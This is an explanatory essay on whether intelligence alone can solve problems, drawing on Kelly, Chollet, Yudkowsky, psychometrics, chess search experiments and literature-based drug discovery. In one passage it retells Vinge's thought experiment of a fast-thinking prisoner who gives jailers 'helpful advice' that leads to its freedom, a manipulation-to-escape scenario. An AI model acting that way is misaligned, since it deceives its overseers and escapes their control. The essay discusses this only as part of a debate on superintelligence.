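# Can intelligence alone solve problems? Speed, stored knowledge, learning and other people

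## The claim and what it means by intelligence

Thinkism is the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word in 2008 to attack the belief. His target was the singularity, a forecast that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular. In this forecast, a machine more intelligent than any person builds a still more intelligent one, and so on until machines have quickly solved every technical problem, including ageing and death. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly accepted that such a machine might well exist by 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared. He wrote that the forecast confuses intelligence with work and rests on "the misguided idea that intelligence alone can solve problems".

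François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, took a related view in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He treated a brain as one part of a system that also contains a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that if only the brain improves, the other parts hold it back, and added that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make a social form of the claim in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They trace even the most advanced human ideas to shared language, cooperation and learning that builds up over generations, and they think it misleading to credit exceptional individuals.

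The main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned that machines more intelligent than people would be dangerous. He answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky does not believe that a mind can solve problems regardless of its surroundings, and he knew of no major writer on his side who did. But by intelligence he means much more than quick thinking. He includes learning from experience and every human cognitive talent, "and not just the mathy parts", so social skill counts too. He has in mind the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, which is far wider than the gap between an ordinary person and a clever one. Much of the disagreement, though not all, comes from this difference in meaning.

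### Three strengths of the claim

Kelly came close to the boldest version of the claim when he wrote that an intelligence that runs no experiments and builds no prototypes "can have thoughts but not results". Read literally, that means intelligence alone achieves nothing. Deductive problems are counterexamples, because their answers follow from what somebody has already stated, as a theorem follows from its axioms or a forced checkmate from the rules of chess. A player who finds the checkmate has produced a result by thinking. The player did learn the rules from other people, but if "alone" rules out even knowing what the problem is, the claim becomes trivial.

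Kelly's own examples are how cells age, how to cure cancer and how to make nuclear fusion work. These are empirical problems, whose answers depend on facts about the world that nobody has yet observed. His argument that solving them requires experiments is a serious one, but it doesn't obviously apply to mathematics.

Kelly's later version is more careful. "Intelligence is needed but is not sufficient", he wrote in *The Thinkism Fallacy* (2022), on the same blog. The other ingredients he lists include data, experience, perseverance and context, but also creativity, imagination and intuition. Many people would call the last three forms of intelligence. If they are right, part of his claim is that some forms of intelligence are not sufficient without others.

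Chollet's wording points to a third version, in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Exceptional intelligence, he wrote, does not by itself confer "proportionally exceptional power", and the important word is "proportionally". A toy formula makes the differences easier to see. Let the result R depend on intelligence I and evidence E as

R = √(I × E).

R is zero without evidence, however large I becomes, so intelligence achieves nothing alone. R is also zero without intelligence, which makes intelligence necessary but not sufficient. With E fixed above zero, a hundredfold increase in I raises R only tenfold, so intelligence has diminishing returns. All three versions of the claim therefore hold under this formula, but R still grows without limit as I grows. A ceiling requires a different formula, such as one in which R equals the smaller of I and E. Evidence then becomes a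 bottleneck once I exceeds E, and more intelligence adds nothing.

Yudkowsky accepts diminishing returns in the milder sense. In the MIRI reply he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress in AI might speed up by a factor of 50. In the toy formula, that guess corresponds to raising I to a power of about 0.57, not far from the square root. The two camps can therefore agree that returns diminish and still disagree about how far capabilities can rise. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same concession. It grants that capabilities run into bottlenecks and that more intelligence may not turn directly into more power. But it denies that the bottlenecks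 must be near the human level, and Chollet's argument gives no specific reason to think they are.

### Four meanings of intelligence

The narrowest meaning of intelligence is processing speed, or how fast a mind or machine carries out elementary mental steps, regardless of what it knows. A slightly wider meaning is the ability to connect stored facts, which are those a mind, library or machine holds before work on a problem begins. For example, someone who knows that a drug thins the blood and that a certain illness thickens it can infer that the drug might help treat the illness, without observing anything new.

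Psychologists who give mental tests usually use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, or g. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. Correlation measures this kind of tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two scores rise together in perfect step and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Statisticians extract g as the common factor behind the positive correlations between test scores. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, or spread, in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. An IQ score estimates g on a scale that puts the average person at 100, so it ranks people against each other rather than counting units of intelligence.

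A dispute about g bears directly on thinkism. Most psychometric models treat g as a cause, a real property of a person that produces good scores on all kinds of tests. On the rival view, g is a consequence of the scores, as a share index is a consequence of share prices. Nobody can raise the index without changing any of the prices. If g is like that, it is not a separate thing, so nobody can raise "intelligence alone".

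The widest meaning of intelligence is the whole capacity to reach goals, including learning. The machine intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range matters because an agent that cannot foresee its environment has to learn about it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, collects similar definitions from other researchers, including Kurzweil's, which refers to the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Kelly writes that customers will soon buy IQ in whatever amount they can afford, and he counts data and experience among the other things that intelligence has to be combined with before it is really useful. Kurzweil and Kelly could both be right, because they mean different things by intelligence.

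A coin example shows why the choice of meaning matters. Suppose that a bent coin would land heads 73% of the time, that nobody has flipped it yet, and that the problem is to find the percentage. A mind with only processing speed has no reason to favour either side, so it answers 50%. If it were a thousand times faster, it would give the same answer a thousand times sooner. If intelligence means only speed, Kelly's claim is nearly true by definition, because speed is what remains of a mind without its knowledge, learning and evidence.

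Now give the coin to a mind with the whole capacity to reach goals. It flips the coin and learns. Yudkowsky's own illustration of learning, in the MIRI reply, is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives 1/2. After 9 heads and 3 tails, it gives 10/14, or about 71%. After 146 heads and 54 tails, it gives 147/202, or about 73%. Under this meaning, intelligence includes both flipping the coin and learning from the flips, so intelligence solved the problem, and the claim that it cannot is false.

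The other two meanings fall in between. A mind that connects stored facts could work out the 73% without flipping the coin, but only if it already held the right facts about the coin's shape and how bent coins fall. A high g score predicts that a person will do better than most at many kinds of problems, but it does not show which of those problems the person could have solved with less knowledge.

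Laplace's rule still depends on observed flips, and Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that a general learner needs some experience before it can solve a specific problem, but he disputes how much. If a coin keeps repeating the cycle heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles near one third for heads and never does better, while a person soon notices the cycle and predicts almost every flip. A better learner can therefore get more out of the same evidence, and to that extent intelligence can substitute for data. The coin example doesn't show how far it can do so for ageing or cancer.

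Chollet objected to the widest meaning of intelligence, denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds in which a thousand heads in a row give no hint about the next flip. Nobody lives in such a world, where learning would be impossible. His reply seems right, because the theorem allows for methods that work very widely in a world with regularities. But it doesn't show how widely any actual mind can work.

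A definition of intelligence can settle the question in advance, in either direction. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by success, so it makes little sense to ask them what else success requires. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger hold that intelligence is collective from the start, and under that definition no individual could ever solve a problem by intelligence alone. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, avoid this by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. An engineer with a computer has far more techne than an equally intelligent ancestor who had only stone tools.

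### Intelligence as a number of connections

The idea that intelligence consists of connections is older than the debate over machines. It began with the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats, which Robert Woodworth recounts in his memoir *Edward Lee Thorndike* (1952). Thorndike would put a kitten in a slatted box with a loose bolt on the door and a bit of fish outside. The kitten usually tried many things before it touched the bolt. Over a series of trials, the useless movements faded and the right one came sooner. Thorndike concluded that a satisfying outcome stamps in the connection between a situation and a response. When he later found that monkeys learned faster, he supposed that monkeys were superior to cats, and even humans to monkeys, fundamentally because they formed connections more easily.

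By 1926 this had become a theory of human intelligence. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues proposed "that quality of intellect depends upon quantity of connections". On this view, a person who reasons better has more connections, and subtler ones, rather than a separate power of reasoning that others lack. Thorndike meant this as an alternative to Spearman's general factor, and the two argued about it for decades. However, an obituary, *Prof. Edward L. Thorndike*, suggests that the quantity hypothesis was perhaps the nearest he came to Spearman's position. That makes sense, because the total number of connections is a single quantity on which people differ.

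The sampling theory can explain Spearman's correlations without a general power of mind. Suppose two tests each draw on 100 connections, 40 of which they share, and people acquire each connection independently of the others. If all the connections count equally, the scores will correlate at 40/100, or 0.4, purely because of the overlap. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) discusses this explanation, which had few supporters for most of the twentieth century but has since regained support.

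Thorndike and colleagues also checked whether the level of difficulty a person can reach merely reflects their speed. They used data from a colleague, Hunsicker, who timed 82 adults and 81 schoolchildren on easy arithmetic and sentence-completion problems, then gave each person harder ones until they could no longer get half of them right. Speed and level correlated at a little under 0.5, so differences in one accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in the other. The group judged this far too low for speed on easy tasks to serve as a measure of intellect. Army psychologists had also doubled the time limit on their intelligence examinations and found that scores under the two limits correlated at 0.967, so extra time hardly changed who did well.

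Thorndike's theory is awkward for thinkism because the connections it describes come from experience. Woodworth reports that the only general ability Thorndike recognised was the ability to learn them. A mind rich in connections has therefore already learned a good deal, so we cannot treat its intelligence as something that existed before the learning began.

Alexander Savi and three colleagues gave a similar idea a mathematical form in *The Wiring of Intelligence* (2019). They describe each person as a network of facts and procedures that grows through learning. Each fact or procedure is either mastered or not, and two can be linked only if they are in the same state. In *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021) give the example of a child learning addition. A memorised sum stands by itself. Sums that the child can do by one procedure form a connected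 cluster, as do sums that the child systematically gets wrong because of a faulty procedure.

The rule about links produces the correlations. In the simplest case, two items in the same cluster always match, while two items in different clusters match half the time by luck. If the probability that two items share a cluster is 0.4, they match with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Across a population, people who have mastered one item are therefore more likely to have mastered the other, and a g factor appears in their test scores even though the model contains no general ability.

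Chance affects such growth more than one might expect. Savi and colleagues illustrate this with Pólya's urn, which starts with one white and one black marble. Someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws strongly affect later ones, so one urn may settle at mostly white and another at mostly black, although both started the same and followed the same rule. If white marbles stand for mastered skills, two children with the same endowment and schooling could end up with quite different abilities.

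Savi and colleagues acknowledge that their model applies mainly to acquired knowledge and skill, and that its mathematics describes a finished network. Once nodes and links come and go, as they must in a growing child, the positive correlations are no longer guaranteed. A more serious problem is that certain network models and certain factor models are mathematically equivalent, so both can fit the same test scores equally well. Savi and colleagues have shown that g could arise from learned connections, but not that it does. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or change one ingredient of their thinking and leave the others as they were.

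## What faster processing adds when knowledge stays the same

Finding out what processing speed contributes would require speeding up a mind without changing its knowledge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined doing this to a dog. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and clearly expected that it would not. He allowed that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how.

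A mind that is only faster could still achieve something. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. Over several of the prisoner's years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. But the prisoner starts with a human mind, which includes language and some understanding of jailers.

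In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term speed superintelligence for a mind that can do everything a human mind does, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times the biological speed. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for what felt like hours. Bostrom has a separate category for minds that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, calls this quality superintelligence and explains it by the difference between humans and other animals. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes the same distinction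 when he writes that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs".

Hutter also asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if both always give the same answers and one gives them sooner. The difference in speed affects what they can solve only when there is a deadline, because the slower program would solve some problems too late. So extra speed helps a mind whose methods would eventually solve the problem, and Vinge's dog presumably has no such methods. For minds that do, the advantage could be enormous. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and argues that strong superiority in only one or two respects may be decisive.

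### Reaction times and test scores

Nobody can run a person at 10,000 times normal speed, but people do differ in speed. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) compared reaction times with intelligence scores in 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice task, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown.

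Simple reaction times correlated with intelligence scores at −0.27 to −0.32, depending on the age group, and four-choice reaction times at −0.44 to −0.53. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tend to have shorter reaction times. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variance in scores that is associated with reaction time, which is 7 to 10% for the simple task and 19 to 28% for the four-choice task. When Der and Deary pooled the age groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58, but this exaggerates the link because older people are slower and score lower.

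Processing speed and intelligence are linked, but the link has several possible causes. Fast processing might produce intelligence, some feature of the brain might produce both, or faster people might score higher because the intelligence test is timed. The test Der and Deary used allows ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so a quick person reaches more of them.

Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, examined how time limits affect the link between reasoning and reaction time in 200 people. Each part of the reasoning test had a limit of three or four minutes. In the speed task, a plus sign appeared in one, two or four rectangles, and people pressed the matching key. Reasoning and reaction time correlated at −0.42, and at −0.32 after a statistical adjustment for people running out of time, so the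 time limit explained only a little of the link.

Borter and colleagues then split reaction time into a basic part, which stayed the same regardless of the number of rectangles, and a part that grew with the number of choices. The basic part comes closer to pure processing speed, and its correlation with adjusted reasoning was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The part that grew with the number of choices correlated at −0.48. Most of the participants were university students and their average IQ was 110, so the figures might differ in the wider population. If they hold up, intelligent people are quick at choosing between options but not especially quick at seeing a signal and pressing a key.

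Choosing quickly could itself depend on something other than speed. Many psychologists model a simple decision as a process of gradually collecting evidence until there is enough for one answer. The average rate at which the evidence moves towards the correct answer is called the drift rate. It predicts general intelligence well, and psychologists often call it processing speed. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) object to that name in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*. They used a model in which evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong one build up separately. Suppose one person gathers 3 units a second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, while another gathers 5 and 4. The second person gathers more than twice as much evidence in total, but the first has a larger difference between the two rates. Weigard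 and colleagues concluded that drift rate mostly reflects this difference. In a review, Mashburn and colleagues (2023) similarly treat attention as more fundamental than speed in explaining why people differ in intelligence.

On hard problems, the relation between speed and intelligence reverses. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed the scores of 1,176 young adults on 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. People with higher general intelligence were quicker to reach correct answers on the first eight puzzles but slower on the other sixteen. They may still have carried out each mental step quickly but taken more steps, for instance by holding off a decision until they had worked through the parts of the puzzle. The time a person takes over a hard problem is therefore a poor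 guide to processing speed.

### Speeding people up with nicotine

An experiment can separate cause from correlation by making people faster and then testing them again. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this by giving 47 people nicotine through the skin. Each person was tested on both nicotine and a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with the Sternberg task, in which a person memorises a short list and then decides whether an item was on it. They also timed the P3, an electrical brain response that typically appears about a third of a second after a stimulus.

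In their conference summary, *Faster equals smarter?*, Schubert and colleagues reported that nicotine sped up people's reaction times and brain responses. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 2.6% of the time for reaction times (p = .026) and 1% of the time for the brain response (p = .010). For the intelligence test the figure was 7.8% (p = .078), above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that nicotine had no effect on test performance and that this contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that brain structure affects both speed and intelligence.

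That conclusion is too strong for a study of 47 people. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that people's scores and reaction times each correlate at 0.9 when they repeat the measurement, close to what Der and Deary report for their own test and four-choice task. The observed difference would then be a little under 2 points on an IQ scale, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Nicotine is therefore unlikely to have changed scores by more than about 4 points in either direction.

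The speed theory, however, predicts a much smaller change than that. On the same assumption, nicotine shortened reaction times by only about 0.15 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people and equals 15 points of IQ. Suppose that speed is the whole reason for a correlation of 0.5 between quickness and intelligence. The expected gain is then

0.15 × 0.5 × 15 ≈ 1.1 IQ points.

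An experiment with 47 people would detect a true gain of that size only about one time in five. Raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 300 people. So the result is evidence against the idea that a small increase in speed makes people much more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. *Smoking and Raven IQ* found that people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult test of reasoning with patterns, in a session with smoking than in one without. The researchers took this as a sign that nicotine enhances the processes underlying intelligence. But people know whether they have just smoked, so their expectations could have affected their scores. If they were regular smokers, withdrawal may also have lowered their scores in the session without smoking, and smoking may only have restored their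 usual performance. The nicotine patch experiment controlled better for expectations because it was blind.

Nicotine can also affect more than speed. A University of Copenhagen psychologist told ScienceNordic that people on nicotine had long seemed to perform better because they answered faster. When she measured accuracy separately from speed, her findings indicated that they answered faster but less accurately. If a drug affects attention or caution as well as speed, test scores can't isolate the effect of speed, whether they rise or fall.

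Training is another way to make people faster, but the evidence on it conflicts. Schirner and colleagues cite research in which gains from speed training did not carry over to unpractised tasks. *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* cites studies that link speed training to better everyday functioning and a later onset of dementia. The human evidence as a whole shows that speed and intelligence are correlated, but not how much of the link is causal. It also concerns small differences in speed, whereas Vinge and Bostrom considered speedups by factors of thousands or millions.

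### Search against learned knowledge in games

Machines allow a much cleaner experiment, because a programmer can hold a program's knowledge fixed and multiply its processing by 100,000. Chess is convenient for this because its problems are deductive and its results are easy to score.

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected score. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

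1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 64%, and one rated 400 points higher is expected to score 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so the same rating on two different scales need not mean the same strength.

A chess program searches by trying a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, and judging the positions it reaches. It has to judge them because it can almost never follow a line to the end of the game. In a modern program, a neural network judges the positions and makes a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what the program has learned about chess.

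Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained such a network by having it play itself for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, which cost $43.20 to rent. He then froze the network and measured its strength with different amounts of search. Without search, when the program played the move the network rated most promising, its rating was 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds, the same network reached 3,251. If the Elo formula held across such a wide gap, the version without search would score about one point in every 10,000 games against the version with it.

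| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

The ratings come from 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish at restricted strength. Each has a margin of error of about 50 points, and the rating at 1,000 searches was about 100 points lower in matches against a second version of Stockfish. Even so, each tenfold increase in searches clearly added less than the one before. A player that thinks ten times faster can do ten times as many searches in the same five seconds. Between 100 and 1,000 searches, doubling the number of searches added about 140 points on average, enough to score 69% against the slower version. Between 10,000 and 100,000, it added about 41 points, enough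 to score only 56%.

Braun also trained a network with less than a thirteenth as many weights to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of 2,873, about the same as the large network reached with 1,000. A hundred times as much search therefore made up for the poorer knowledge. The total computation increased less than a hundredfold, since a small network usually takes less computation to run. But the small network gained only 176 points from its last tenfold increase in search. Even if the gains stopped shrinking, it would need several more such increases to match the large network's best rating.

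Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had already measured this trade-off between knowledge and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. He trained about 200 networks, varying their size and training time, then varied how much they searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, a network given ten times as much computing during training needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. For example, it could match a network that used 300 search steps per move while using only about 20. The trade-off held until the search was down to a single step.

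Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. However, a program can use its training in every later game without repeating it, while it has to search again at each move.

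In Jones's experiments, a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two thirds of their games, until play approached perfection. He noticed that a lottery gives the same figure. Suppose one player draws 200 random numbers, the other draws 100, and the highest number wins. Each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps a program with more computing has more strategies to choose from, though Jones acknowledged that the match might be a coincidence.

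In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second and judged them with a network trained by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won the match without losing a game. AlphaZero's large network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish did, and it ran on specialised chips, so the result is not quite a victory of knowledge over raw processing. But it does show that a program can benefit more from using its processing to judge a few positions well than to examine many.

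In games, fast processing can also produce knowledge, so the two are separate only when the knowledge is held fixed. Braun's program learned by comparing its network's first guess with the result of a search, then adjusting the network to bring its next guess closer to that result. In two and a half days it completed 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulated lines of play. A machine a thousand times slower would have needed almost seven years.

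### What a doubling of speed buys

The shrinking gains from search have a simple mathematical cause. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking one move ahead means examining 35 positions, looking two moves ahead means 35 × 35 = 1,225, and looking d moves ahead means 35^d, where a move by either player counts as one. With time to examine N positions, a program that tries everything reaches a depth of

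d = log N / log 35.

Doubling the speed doubles N and adds log 2 / log 35 ≈ 0.2 moves to the search depth. The program has to be 35 times faster to search one move deeper, and a thousandfold increase in speed adds just under two moves.

Good chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If a program has already found one safe move, and then finds that an opponent's reply to a second move would win the program's queen, it can drop the second move without examining the other 34 replies. At its best, pruning cuts the number of positions in a search d moves deep from about 35^d to about 35^(d/2), which doubles the depth that a program can reach in a given time. In that case, doubling the program's speed adds about 0.4 of a move to the depth. At 70 million positions a second, a minute of searching reaches a depth of about 6 moves without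 pruning and 12 with it.

Pruning works this well only if the program examines the best move first in each position. To do that every time, it would already have to know the best moves, so 0.4 is an upper limit that a program approaches as its guesses improve. How much extra speed helps therefore depends on knowledge, even in this mechanical procedure.

Knowledge can help much more if it rules out moves that are legal but pointless. Suppose a player can reliably narrow each position to three serious candidates. Even without pruning, the same minute of thought reaches a depth of 20 moves instead of 6, and each doubling of speed adds 0.63 of a move instead of 0.2. A program that tried all 35 moves in each position would have to be more than 10^21 times faster to search as deeply. But if the best move is not among the three, no amount of speed will find it unless the player widens the search.

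Extra speed also stops helping beyond some point. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where a perfect strategy is easy to learn and no mind, however fast, can improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, and a program that searched every possible game would find it, but there are far too many games for any computer to search.

Chess problems are deductive, so a program can check its guesses without observing anything outside itself. Speed helps a great deal on such problems, and helps more when better knowledge guides the search. Running a dog's mind faster would not enable it to search for human insights, because it has no list of possible insights to try and no way to recognise a correct one.

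## What can be found by connecting facts already known

Published knowledge implies far more than anyone has concluded from it, but how much a reader can learn by working out those implications depends on whether the problem is deductive or empirical. If one mathematician proves that every A is a B, and another proves in a different journal that every B is a C, anyone who reads both papers can be sure that every A is a C without doing an experiment.

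Suppose one medical paper reports that substance A lowers the level of B in the blood, and another reports that patients with disease C have too much B. Together, these findings suggest that A might treat C. However, the high level of B might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, A might lower B too little to matter, or A might do harm in some other way. Connecting facts can only suggest an answer to an empirical question like this one, so somebody still has to try A on patients.

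### Fish oil, magnesium and the medical library

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began publishing suggestions of this kind that he had found by searching the medical literature. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains why there should be many of them. Scientists cope with the growth of science by splitting into specialties, each with a literature small enough to read. The number of possible links between specialties grows much faster than the number of papers, and hardly anyone reads widely enough to notice them.

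Swanson's method starts with articles about a problem C, usually a disease. The searcher looks in them for a bodily change B that accompanies the disease, then looks for articles that link B to a substance A but do not mention the disease. Finally, the searcher checks that the articles on A and the articles on C never cite each other, and that no other article cites both. If so, it is quite possible that nobody has considered A and C together.

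Swanson's first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about later discovery software, describes his steps. He found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for articles about these blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

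*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed the patients to water as cold as 10°C and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the typical time had risen from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

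With so few patients, the result could have been due to luck. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, there would be about a 12% chance that at least five of the six were in the fish-oil group. The result was encouraging, but the trial did not prove much by itself. It also found a difference between two groups of patients that the argument about thick blood alone gives no reason to expect.

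In his second case, in 1988, Swanson found 11 indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, which he proposed as a possible cause. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of disturbed electrical activity in the brain, and spreading depression may play a part in migraine. A looser connection was that some researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and others had linked epilepsy with migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took more of it.

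Controlled trials gave more mixed results. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a review, lists two from 1996. In one, with 81 adults, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. In the other, with 69 adults, 29% of patients responded well to magnesium, the same share as on the placebo. *Magnesium and Migraine* collected eight trials of magnesium for prevention, of which seven had at least some favourable result. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, pooled trials and estimated that magnesium prevents about 0.8 attacks a month, with a margin of error that includes no effect. They also estimated that it makes attacks less severe by 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5. Magnesium probably helps with migraine, but after 38 years the size of the effect is still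 uncertain.

Connecting known facts can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Swanson and Smalheiser knew of evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. When they looked for indirect links, they found one suggesting that the drug could worsen patients' mental decline. Both possible effects had support in published work, but no one could tell which was larger by rereading it.

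### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Thirty-four years after the fish-oil paper, the London company BenevolentAI searched for a COVID-19 treatment in much the same way, but with far more help from computers. It had built a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is something like a drug, a protein or a disease and each link is a reported relation between two of them. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's researchers used the graph.

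In January 2020 the graph contained little about the new coronavirus, so the team first used software to add about 40,000 links from recent papers on coronaviruses. They then extracted 556 human proteins linked to the infection and mapped 2,286 interactions between them. A small cluster of these proteins takes part in endocytosis, the process by which a cell takes in material from outside. This suggested that the virus might enter cells this way and that a drug might block it. In severe cases the immune system also overreacts, so the team searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both endocytosis and the signals that drive inflammation.

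The graph returned 16 drugs. At normal doses, nine of them would bind too weakly to the enzymes that help the virus enter cells. Of the other seven, baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, looked most likely to reach a high enough concentration in the body to do both jobs. The search took 48 hours, and the team published its suggestion in February. Scientists chose each question, decided which results made biological sense and added their own knowledge, and Smith and colleagues, who worked for the company, do not present the result as a machine's discovery.

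But baricitinib could plausibly have made patients worse, because it blocks enzymes that cells also use in one of their defences against viruses. Smith and colleagues had reasons to doubt this, but it took trials to find out. In the first large trial, 1,033 patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir either with or without baricitinib. Among those who needed the most breathing support short of a ventilator tube, the typical recovery time was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 days without it. In another trial, 62 of 764 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 100 of 761 on standard care.

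The RECOVERY trial in Britain was much larger, with 4,148 patients on baricitinib and 4,008 on usual care alone (HDR UK, *New RECOVERY trial result*). *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2022) confirmed that the drug saves lives, but found a smaller benefit than the earlier trials had. All the randomised evidence together suggests that drugs of this class reduce deaths among hospital patients by about a fifth. RECOVERY was still enrolling patients for this comparison in December 2021, nearly two years after the 48-hour search.

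These trials showed that baricitinib works, but not that the reasoning behind its use was right. Doctors already knew that it calms inflammation, and other anti-inflammatory drugs also reduce deaths from COVID-19. The new part of the reasoning, about endocytosis, may have contributed nothing. Smith and colleagues think the antiviral effect is real and cite laboratory evidence for it, but the death rates could have been the same if the drug worked only by calming inflammation.

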